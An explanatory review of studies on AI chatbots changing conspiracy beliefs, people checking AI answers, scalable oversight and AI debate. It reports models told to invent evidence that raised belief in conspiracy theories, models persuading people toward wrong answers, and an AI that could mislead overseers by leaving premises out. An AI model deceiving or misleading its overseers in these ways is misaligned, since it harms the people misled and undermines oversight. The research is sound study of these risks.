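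After about eight minutes of conversation, belief had fallen 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in one experiment (*d* = 1.15) and 12.3 points more in another (*d* = 0.79). Most of the interventions in an earlier review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023), had much less effect. About half of them were priming tasks, such as prompting people to think analytically, and their effects were mostly small.

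Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that their belief had returned to its earlier level. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview lowered their ratings by about 6 points more than the comparison group. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims they checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary for journalists. In September 2026 the researchers corrected their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original paper, but the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

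The method has also reduced prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. ADL, which supported the research, reported in a 2025 press release, *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, that belief fell by 16% and that favourability towards Jews rose by 25% among people who had started with an unfavourable view of them.

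This kind of chatbot adds information, which an argument map does not. If the resident said a car ban would clean the air, a map could show her that she had assumed the traffic would disappear, while a chatbot could tell her what happened to traffic in a city that tried a ban.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Many features of the original conversations could have changed people's minds. The AI gave facts, but it was also polite, fluent and long-winded, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in two experiments, the first with GPT-4 and the second with GPT-5.2. The participants were 2,193 American believers whose initial ratings averaged just over 80. The table shows how far belief fell.

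| | Experiment | People | Average fall (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | First | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | First | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | First | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants told they were debating the AI | First | 131 | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | First | 132 | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's evidence | First | 164 | 13.3 |
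| First rating came before participants described their evidence in detail | First | 137 | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | First | 129 | 3.8 |
| Standard dialogue | Second | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | Second | 364 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | Second | 203 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only barring the AI from using evidence and reasoning made a detectable difference. It reduced the effect by about 7 points (interval 3 to 11). Of the people who started on the "true" side of the scale, 16.5% crossed to the "false" side after a standard dialogue, compared with 5.7% after a dialogue with this restriction.

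The other changes may still matter a little, because the groups were too small for the experiment to reliably detect differences below about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect of the standard dialogue. The six variants are more informative together. Their average effect was 0.6 points larger than the standard dialogue's, with an interval from 2.1 points smaller to 3.3 points larger. So it probably makes little difference whether people see the AI as a neutral partner or as an opponent that has said it wants to change their minds.

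Brevity didn't seem to hurt either. When told to be brief, the model wrote about 600 words per conversation instead of 1,200. It dropped much of the friendly material but only a third of its factual claims.

In the second experiment, a single message had an estimated 79% of the standard dialogue's effect. The interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the rest of the dialogue may have added a fair amount or nothing. This counts somewhat against the theory that people change their minds because a patient partner listens and responds, since a person who reads one message has no chance to object and almost no relationship with the AI.

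However, the message did respond to reasons the participant had already written down. Neither experiment included a general rebuttal that ignored those reasons, so we can't tell how much answering each person's own reasons helped. The studies of tailored arguments on other topics had mixed results.

Deference to a machine doesn't explain the results well. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. People who trust AI more change their minds more, but when Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, they estimated that people with fairly low trust still lowered their belief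 ratings by about 11 points more than the comparison group.

### Facts, logic and stories

The experiment in *Just the Facts* did not test facts separately from logic, though the title suggests that facts produced the effect. The prompt for the weakest condition banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and every other strategy based on reason. The AI could say that it thought the theory was false, but it could not cite a fact or point out a contradiction.

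Both kinds of argument appeared in the other conditions. To someone who doubts the Moon landings, the AI might explain that a rod along the top of the flag held it out, a fact the believer may not know. It might also say that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over fifty years, which is mostly an inference from things the believer already accepts. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that used only the second kind of argument, which would come much closer to pure decomposition.

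The researchers' analysis of the AI's messages can't separate the two either. Belief fell more when messages scored highly for facts and evidence or cited sources and experts, but not when they used rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. But the score for facts and evidence also covered alternative explanations and the exposure of fallacies, because the AI tended to use these together with contradicting evidence. The researchers classed 47% of GPT-4's individual claims as specific facts and 4% as logical inferences. GPT-5.2 relied more on logic, with 37% specific facts and 16% logical inferences. Belief fell further with GPT-5.2, but that experiment also had different participants, and the newer model may have argued better in other ways.

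The weakest condition was also not a fair test of persuasion by other means. The AI told one believer that the Moon-landing theory was "like a thrilling book or movie", and compared questions about Kennedy's assassination to a game of telephone. People who had just described their evidence could reasonably feel that the AI was avoiding it. When participants explained their reactions, 24% of those in this condition complained that the AI was superficial or off the point, compared with 4% in the other conditions. A relevant story from someone who had left a conspiracy movement might do much better.

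The chatbot also did not always follow the ban on reasoning. In one reply, it argued by comparison, asking a believer to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret and then to imagine keeping one across the world for centuries. Some of the 3.8-point fall could therefore come from reasoning, and some would probably have happened without any attempt at persuasion.

Other comparisons also favour evidence, except that ridicule can work too. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 813 Hungarians to different messages about conspiracy theories. Rational counterarguments reduced belief, and so did ridiculing the believers, but appeals to empathy with the people the theories accuse had no effect. It seems unlikely that ridicule worked by improving people's reasoning.

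*Just the Facts* also cites two studies of political persuasion from 2025. Lin and colleagues found that AI canvassers were much less persuasive about elections in Canada and Poland when they could not use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several strategies for persuading people on British political issues and found that telling the AI to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best.

Tone also has some influence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident answers also shifted people's ratings but led fewer of them to switch sides.

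### What stating the reasons does alone

Every believer in these experiments had to give reasons for their belief before hearing from the AI. Giving reasons might by itself weaken a belief, or strengthen it, as happened when Crawford and Ruscio's participants justified their positions.

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* offers a partial test. All participants named a theory and gave reasons for believing it, then described the supporting evidence in more detail on the next page. Most rated their belief after both steps, but one group rated it between them. That group's average rating was 82.5, and the standard group's was 80.5. The 2-point difference could easily be chance, since its interval runs from -1 to 5 points.

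This doesn't support the idea that writing out evidence makes believers more convinced, and at most weakly suggests that it makes them less convinced. That hint could also come from the length of the statement the standard group rated, which averaged 32 words instead of 22 because the AI wrote it from both answers. A longer statement usually contains more details that a person could doubt. Both groups had also already given their reasons once, so the comparison can only show what a second, more detailed account adds.

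The 203 people in the second experiment's comparison group set out their case in full, rated their belief, and talked to the AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. Their ratings then fell by 1.4 points, which includes any regression to the mean and any doubts that surfaced after they wrote down their reasons. The comparison groups in the 2024 experiments changed about as little, with falls of 1% and 3%.

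In the street-epistemologist study, the equivalent fall among people who listed reasons was about 4 points. Regression to the mean was a smaller risk in the chatbot study, where people named their own theory and only had to rate it at 50 or above.

It appears that someone can write down the whole case for a conspiracy theory and remain almost as sure of it. Ratings fell by about 13 points more among people randomly assigned to have the AI answer their case than among people whose case went unanswered. A Moon-landing sceptic who writes that the flag was waving can now inspect that reason, but she has no cause to reject it unless she knows that a rod held the flag out.

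### The same method in favour of conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, the AI had to argue against whatever theory a participant named, whether or not it was false. Another model later labelled about 70% of the theories false or mostly false. In the second experiment, the standard dialogue reduced belief in those theories by 14.0 points relative to the comparison group, and in all theories by 13.2. These averages are so close that people must also have lost confidence in theories that may have been partly true.

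Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when the AI argues for the theory instead. They recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 took part. The AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

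| AI and its instructions | People | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the AI was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. But large shifts were more common in the first experiment when it argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it more often led them to abandon it.

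Participants couldn't check a dozen factual claims in a five-minute conversation, and they had little success in judging which AI to trust. In the first experiment, 27% of the claims the AI used to promote theories were false, compared with 12% of those it used to debunk them. People still rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and thought it no more biased. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the ratings slightly favoured the debunking AI.

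These results change how *Just the Facts* should be read. Believers do respond to evidence, which is hard to explain if they only want to protect their beliefs, but they respond to anything that looks like evidence. This isn't necessarily bad reasoning, since a person who can't test the strength of heated steel has to rely on someone who can. Levy would blame the source. Still, a person whose belief weakens after talking to an honest AI might not have recognised a dishonest one.

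When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, with no clear change in how well it debunked them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory as it went through the facts. Participants in those conversations lowered their belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as when it was allowed to lie.

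True statements could still mislead people. The shopkeeper might write that three shops closed in the year after another town banned cars, and leave out that five had closed the year before. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and a labelling tool would find no loaded language to highlight. An argument map might help more, because anyone who asked what else the conclusion depends on would want to know how many shops normally close.

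After people had talked to an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also gave them a written warning that it might have lied, then a second conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started, so the AI's effect was evidently easy to reverse. But the correction came within minutes and began with an admission from the researchers, which people misled by a chatbot elsewhere are unlikely to receive.

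In the fourth experiment, researchers told four leading models of early 2026 to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence, with the models' normal safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

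### What people wrote afterwards

The 1,272 people in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The effect on these posts differed greatly depending on whether the AI argued for or against the theory. After it argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.

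Promotion had much less effect on what people would post. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 percentage points after conversations with Claude or Grok, but the increase was not quite statistically significant. The share did not change reliably after conversations with Gemini, even though all three models had substantially raised private belief.

Perhaps people entertain a conspiracy theory in private but fear looking foolish if they endorse it in public. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite evidence that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. The AI's debunking affected posts more than its promotion did, even among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for. Caution alone would only have made people post less, but they also became more willing to argue against the theory. The AI had just given them material for such a post,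 and repeating it carries less social risk than endorsing the theory.

The difference could matter for public debate, because a half-believed theory does less damage if nobody repeats it. But these posts were imaginary, and the participants were already unsure of the theory. A committed believer whose friends all share the theory might risk more by posting against it.

### Four weeks of help with fake news

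The conversations also affect belief in theories that were not discussed. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief in other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on average among people whom the AI had argued with. In the experiments where the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, belief in other theories rose. Since these beliefs moved in whichever direction the AI argued, the change looks more like a general shift in attitude than a new skill at spotting the weaknesses such theories share.

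In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) directly tested people's skill at telling real news from fake. The study had 67 participants and ran for three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged alone whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a persuasive chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot had searched the web for each headline and looked for signs that an AI had made the picture.

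Accuracy on the items people discussed with the chatbot rose by about 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one almost always kept it. People had good reason to trust the chatbot on these items, because the researchers had removed the ones it got wrong.

None of this carried over to new items. Before getting any help in a session, people judged items 6.8 points less accurately in week four than in the first session. That fall could be due to chance, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so any improvement was probably small. This is the best measure of lasting skill because participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks.

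Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell more clearly, by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the fall came from fake items, which people increasingly took to be real, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. Players of Bad News, by contrast, had tended to doubt true news as well as fake.

Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot and let their guard down without it. This is possible, but no group did the same tasks without AI, so the study can't rule out that people were just tired or bored by their third session of about forty minutes, especially at the end. The study is therefore much better evidence that the conversations failed to teach anything than that they did harm.

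The failure makes sense given what the chatbot told people. The chatbot got much of its accuracy from searching the web. In a small trial with eight sample items, the version used in the study answered every item correctly with a search and the picture, but only 43% with the picture alone. The evidence that works best against a specific false belief is often too specific to teach people anything else. For example, learning that no newspaper reported a particular riot gives a person a very good reason to reject a picture of it, but doesn't help them judge the next picture.

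Chatbots might teach more if they made people do some of the thinking. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (*r* = 0.29), although they did slightly worse while the chatbot was helping. The researchers tested many such correlations and did not assign the questions at random, so a randomized experiment is needed to test whether the questions helped.

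Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect what they had learned. The researchers classed 27% of them as progressive learners, who began sceptical of the chatbot and gained confidence in it. One complained in the first session that it gave no sources and had taught them nothing, but by week four said it had taught them to check a story against several credible outlets.

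## People judging whether an AI's answer is right

Outside an experiment, nobody filters out the questions a chatbot gets wrong, so people have to decide for themselves whether an answer is right, often on a subject the system knows better than they do. In experiments, people tend to become more confident after an AI argues for its answer, even when the answer is wrong. They judge somewhat better when a second AI argues against the first. Nobody has yet shown that they judge better when the system breaks down its own argument.

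### The overseer's problem

An overseer is a person who must decide whether an AI system's answer or action is right. Suppose a councillor asks an AI whether the car ban would reduce pollution across the whole town, and it answers yes with a page of reasons. She can't model traffic, so she has to judge the answer by the AI's own arguments for it.

A person judging an AI's answers could accept all of them. If the AI is right on 75 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, she will be right on 75 too. To do better, she has to overrule it on more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers are three times as common, so she must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. So as AI systems improve, a person's checks become less likely to do better than accepting every answer, even though the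 remaining mistakes may be serious.

AI developers face the same problem, because they train systems partly on how people rate the answers. If raters reward convincing wrong answers, the system learns to produce more of them. Research on how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system is called scalable oversight.

### An adviser that is right three times in four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question. There was one question each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and then estimated again. They knew that the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions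 correctly.

Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers based this on experiments in which people judged evidence more fairly after considering the opposite.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no reliable effect on overall accuracy.

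Participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would on average have moved to about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards its answers in general. The researchers found no sign that these people were less accurate when the model was right, which they should have been if simple distrust explained both results.

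Despite this benefit, people who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores than those who hadn't (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). The Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong or doubtful and right. The others had mostly deferred to the model with confidence, which is well calibrated when the model is usually right.

Participants overruled a wrong model in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies, worked out the answer from information in them, or both. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, leaving an overseer with fewer clues.

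The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and let them use the web. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about twenty minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

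The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who used the web without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. That group is too small for a close comparison, but two of its members scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

After researching a question, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. If people had found useful evidence and read it well, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. Whenever one of GPT-4's claims checked out, people may have counted it as evidence for the conclusion. Or GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where the easiest web pages to find would mislead anybody. To tell these explanations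 apart, researchers would need a large group to look into the same questions without knowing GPT-4's answers.

The results cast doubt on a more encouraging 2022 study, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they did not, a strategy that works only while people know things the chatbot does not.

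### Persuaded after four mistakes

An overseer who can't judge an AI's argument could still consider how often the AI has been right before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

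For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, twice defending a mistake the student had already made and twice attacking an answer the student had got right. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with the student, and 61% of these students adopted its answer, compared with 95% of students for whom it had been right all four times.

The 61% figure should be compared with the roughly 40% of people who the researchers estimated would have switched by chance, since the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. The bad record clearly reduced the model's influence but didn't remove it. The students had also noticed the record, since they rated the model 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said things that were wrong. On a question with two options, four errors in a row might even have been a reason to pick the answer the model opposed.

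Across all groups, students' average confidence in their answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, but their accuracy was 51% before it and 47% after.

The second experiment was the same except that students never learned the correct answers, and this time the model's record made no difference. It persuaded 89% of students after arguing for four wrong answers and 90% after arguing for four right ones. Most overseers also lack feedback, because they consult the system about things they don't know and may not find out for years whether it was right.

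People resisted better when they had been sure of a correct answer. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the final question was one each student had answered correctly and been most confident about. A model that had made four errors persuaded 21% of students who had received feedback to abandon that answer, and 48% of those who had not. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth among people who were 90% sure of their answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive among people who were 50% sure. The truth therefore seems to have almost no advantage on questions the overseer is unsure about, which are the ones she most needs help with.

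People were not wary at the start either. In the first conversation of a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI.

### Reasons attached to a wrong verdict

An AI that gives its reasons may not be safer than one that gives only a verdict, even though an overseer can examine the reasons. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues also tested this by giving some students no conversation, only a message that named one answer as correct. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong, the bare message persuaded 17% of students and the conversation persuaded 42%.

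Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, found the same pattern with explanations only a sentence or two long. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's feedback and could revise it. Some saw only the word "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. A misleading verdict raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and a misleading reason added another 0.3. Misleading reasons also made people doubt true headlines more than the verdict alone did.

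The title also claims that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, which is less certain. The researchers measured how far each rating moved, and someone who already believes a true headline has little room to move when an honest explanation agrees with her. They also had not planned the comparison in advance.

Still, the logic of an explanation affected what people believed. Danry and colleagues classified the explanations by splitting each into premises, inferences and a conclusion, then checking whether the conclusion followed. When it did not, people believed false headlines about 0.35 points less than when it did. One explanation supported a headline about expansion plans at the broadcaster Newsmax by saying that Newsmax backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true of a company with no plans to expand. A reader who separates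 the premises from the conclusion has a good chance of noticing this, but less chance of noticing a false premise in a valid argument.

### One step for each judge

If people can spot a bad inference, it might help to show them one inference at a time. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, in which subclaims supported the main claim and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations to rebut it.

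Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, but never the review. They estimated how likely the step was to hold. Several people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

This rule catches an argument with one bad step, but it can also reject many sound arguments. If judges correctly pass 90% of sound steps and their errors are independent, a sound five-step argument passes only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

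Ought analysed 49 argument trees, about half of them for false claims. Without any evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the settings that gave the best results, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the experts had also split the argument into subclaims. These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Another reasonable choice of settings gave 59% for the full trees. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

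The quotations probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show that breaking the argument into smaller steps did. The fairest comparison is between 65% and 69%, and Ought says its results don't show whether that difference is real.

### The premise that nobody lists

Ought also found that, under one choice of settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and that in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, stressed its criticism of Chinese Communism, described the political reaction to it, and was excited that the film was spreading. There was no subclaim that the reviewer was excited about the politics in particular, and the excitement was actually about the film's artistic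 view of history.

The second expert could rebut the argument only with quotations, and no passage showed the gap. Labelling tools have the same difficulty with unstated assumptions.

The danger is greater when the AI being judged writes the breakdown, because it decides what the overseer will check. Suppose the councillor asks the AI to set out the argument for the car ban step by step. It lists two premises, that traffic causes most of the dirty air in the centre and that the air makes people ill. She checks both and finds good evidence for them. But the AI has left out the assumption that the traffic would disappear, and she can't tell from the list whether it did so to win her approval or because it never considered the question.

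Careful checking can then make her judgment worse. Suppose she gives each of the two listed premises a 90% chance of being true, and the missing one has a 50% chance. If she thinks the list is complete, her initial confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, while the true probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 41%. Once she has confirmed both listed premises, she is certain, but the true probability is only 50%. Checking has increased her overconfidence from about 40 points to 50.

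The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits this account only in part. The questions GPT-4 wrote for checking its own answers didn't help. But experts who reviewed the lists of questions for its wrong answers thought at least one question in each would probably lead a researcher in the right direction. Often fewer than half would, and the rest wasted people's time.

AI systems that are free to lie also seem to have little need to mislead by omission. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label statements in 3,563 conversations. AIs that argued for a wrong answer made false statements 94% of the time, and only about 1% of all conversations contained a misleading statement without a false one. These labels are rough, since even human coders often disagreed about what was misleading. If overseers became good at catching false statements, a system trained on their approval would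 have more incentive to mislead them by omission.

### Debate between two AIs

An opponent can point out what an argument leaves out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AIs should argue for different answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In the car ban example, the second AI would have a reason to bring up where the traffic would go, because doing so could help it win.

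In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text they had not been able to read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) later found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read and quote a text that the judges could not read. In a similar setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that non-expert human judges reached 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker AI models as judges, found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

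Two newer studies tested people who already had mistaken beliefs about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the pandemic, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts and cited sources. In others a single copy argued for one verdict, which was right half the time. Participants could ask questions in both kinds of session.

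In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write debates on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed.

| | Help the judges received | Right before | Right after |
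|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, judges became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. In the COVID-19 study, their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates (a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335), although they were still overconfident. When a single adviser was wrong, judges who had started out right gave up the right answer about half the time.

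Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped people with mainstream views by 15.2 points, but this figure is the final gap in accuracy between debate and a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy by only 6.9 points, and the rest of the gap came from the single adviser making them less accurate. Sceptics improved by 7 points after debates and by 5 after hearing a single adviser, so debate had no clear advantage for them.

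The larger gain in the second study is harder to interpret. The judges began below 50%, so even if the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. Judging from the size of the group, their final score of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked other judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, 58.4% were right, which was also not reliably better than chance.

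More confident judges were right more often. Of all the judges who had read a debate about the claim, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Some judges then discussed the debate in small groups, but this did not help, with 63% right before the discussion and 62% after. Discussion had helped far more on the card task, but that task has a provable answer, while these groups could not prove a claim about supersonic airliners from a short transcript.

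Both studies also compared debate with a weak alternative, an adviser that researchers assigned to the wrong side half the time. An adviser that says what it believes is much better. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a leading model that chose its own answer. Claude Opus 4.5 surely knows that supersonic airliners existed, so people who asked it would probably have done better than 57.6%. The case for debate rests on situations in which the system might be trying to mislead its overseer, or doesn't know that it is wrong.

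It is also unclear whether debate helps by exposing the structure of an argument. Two language models classified the debaters' tactics in the COVID-19 study. In both classifications, debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims and exposed inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% or 8%. Neither debate study counted how often a debater named a premise that its opponent had left out.

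Reading arguments for both sides can make people's judgments worse even when they already know the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used common-sense questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The expected answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it, and people who read both rated the answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. They rated right answers about 0.7 points lower than people who had read no arguments did, but rated wrong answers almost the same. On questions about social situations, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0.

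The argument against the bedroom was that many people share one. That is true and fair to raise in a debate, but it is a minor point that most people would have been right to ignore. The councillor would have trouble telling whether an objection about displaced traffic was equally minor, because she doesn't know how many drivers would take another route.

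## How to design an assistant that takes arguments apart

An assistant could help the councillor decide how serious the objection about displaced traffic is by showing her what the case for a car ban depends on. But she could also accept its analysis as uncritically as she might have accepted the original answer. The outcome probably depends on design details, such as whether the assistant asks for her opinion before giving its own. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied one or two such details, often on tasks like choosing an exercise or answering film trivia, which people care about much less than their politics.

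### Who takes the argument apart

A language model can map the resident's speech in seconds, but she would probably learn more by doing it herself, even though it might take her half an hour. The Princeton students who drew their own maps became better at reasoning, while readers who relied on a machine's propaganda labels did not. However, the students also had far more practice.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to an ordinary chatbot or one of three that required more effort from users. One prompted users to explain the material themselves, one set quizzes that contrasted different answers, and one gave hints. Everyone studied an academic concept and tried to solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

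Users of the ordinary chatbot scored lowest on average, with 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, yet they rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5. People who had to explain things themselves scored 2.36 on the concept and rated their understanding a little lower, at 4.32. Hints helped most with the puzzle (*d* = 1.14). With only about 21 people in each group, this was the only score improvement clearly beyond chance.

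The assistant and the user can also share the work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a system that made users better at checking and steering the results of data analysis by splitting the analysis into steps and assumptions they could edit. An argument assistant could propose a map with some blank boxes, like the partly finished maps at Princeton. Before offering its own suggestions, it could ask users what else would have to be true, so that they also look for premises it has missed.

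### Questions or statements

Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives an example of a flawed argument from an MIT experiment: violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. An assistant could state that a single case doesn't prove a general rule, or it could ask whether one stabbing shows what games do to players in general.

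In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got explanations from an AI that was always correct, some got the relevant information as questions, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were the best at spotting flawed statements. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, questions also made people want more information before they made up their minds.

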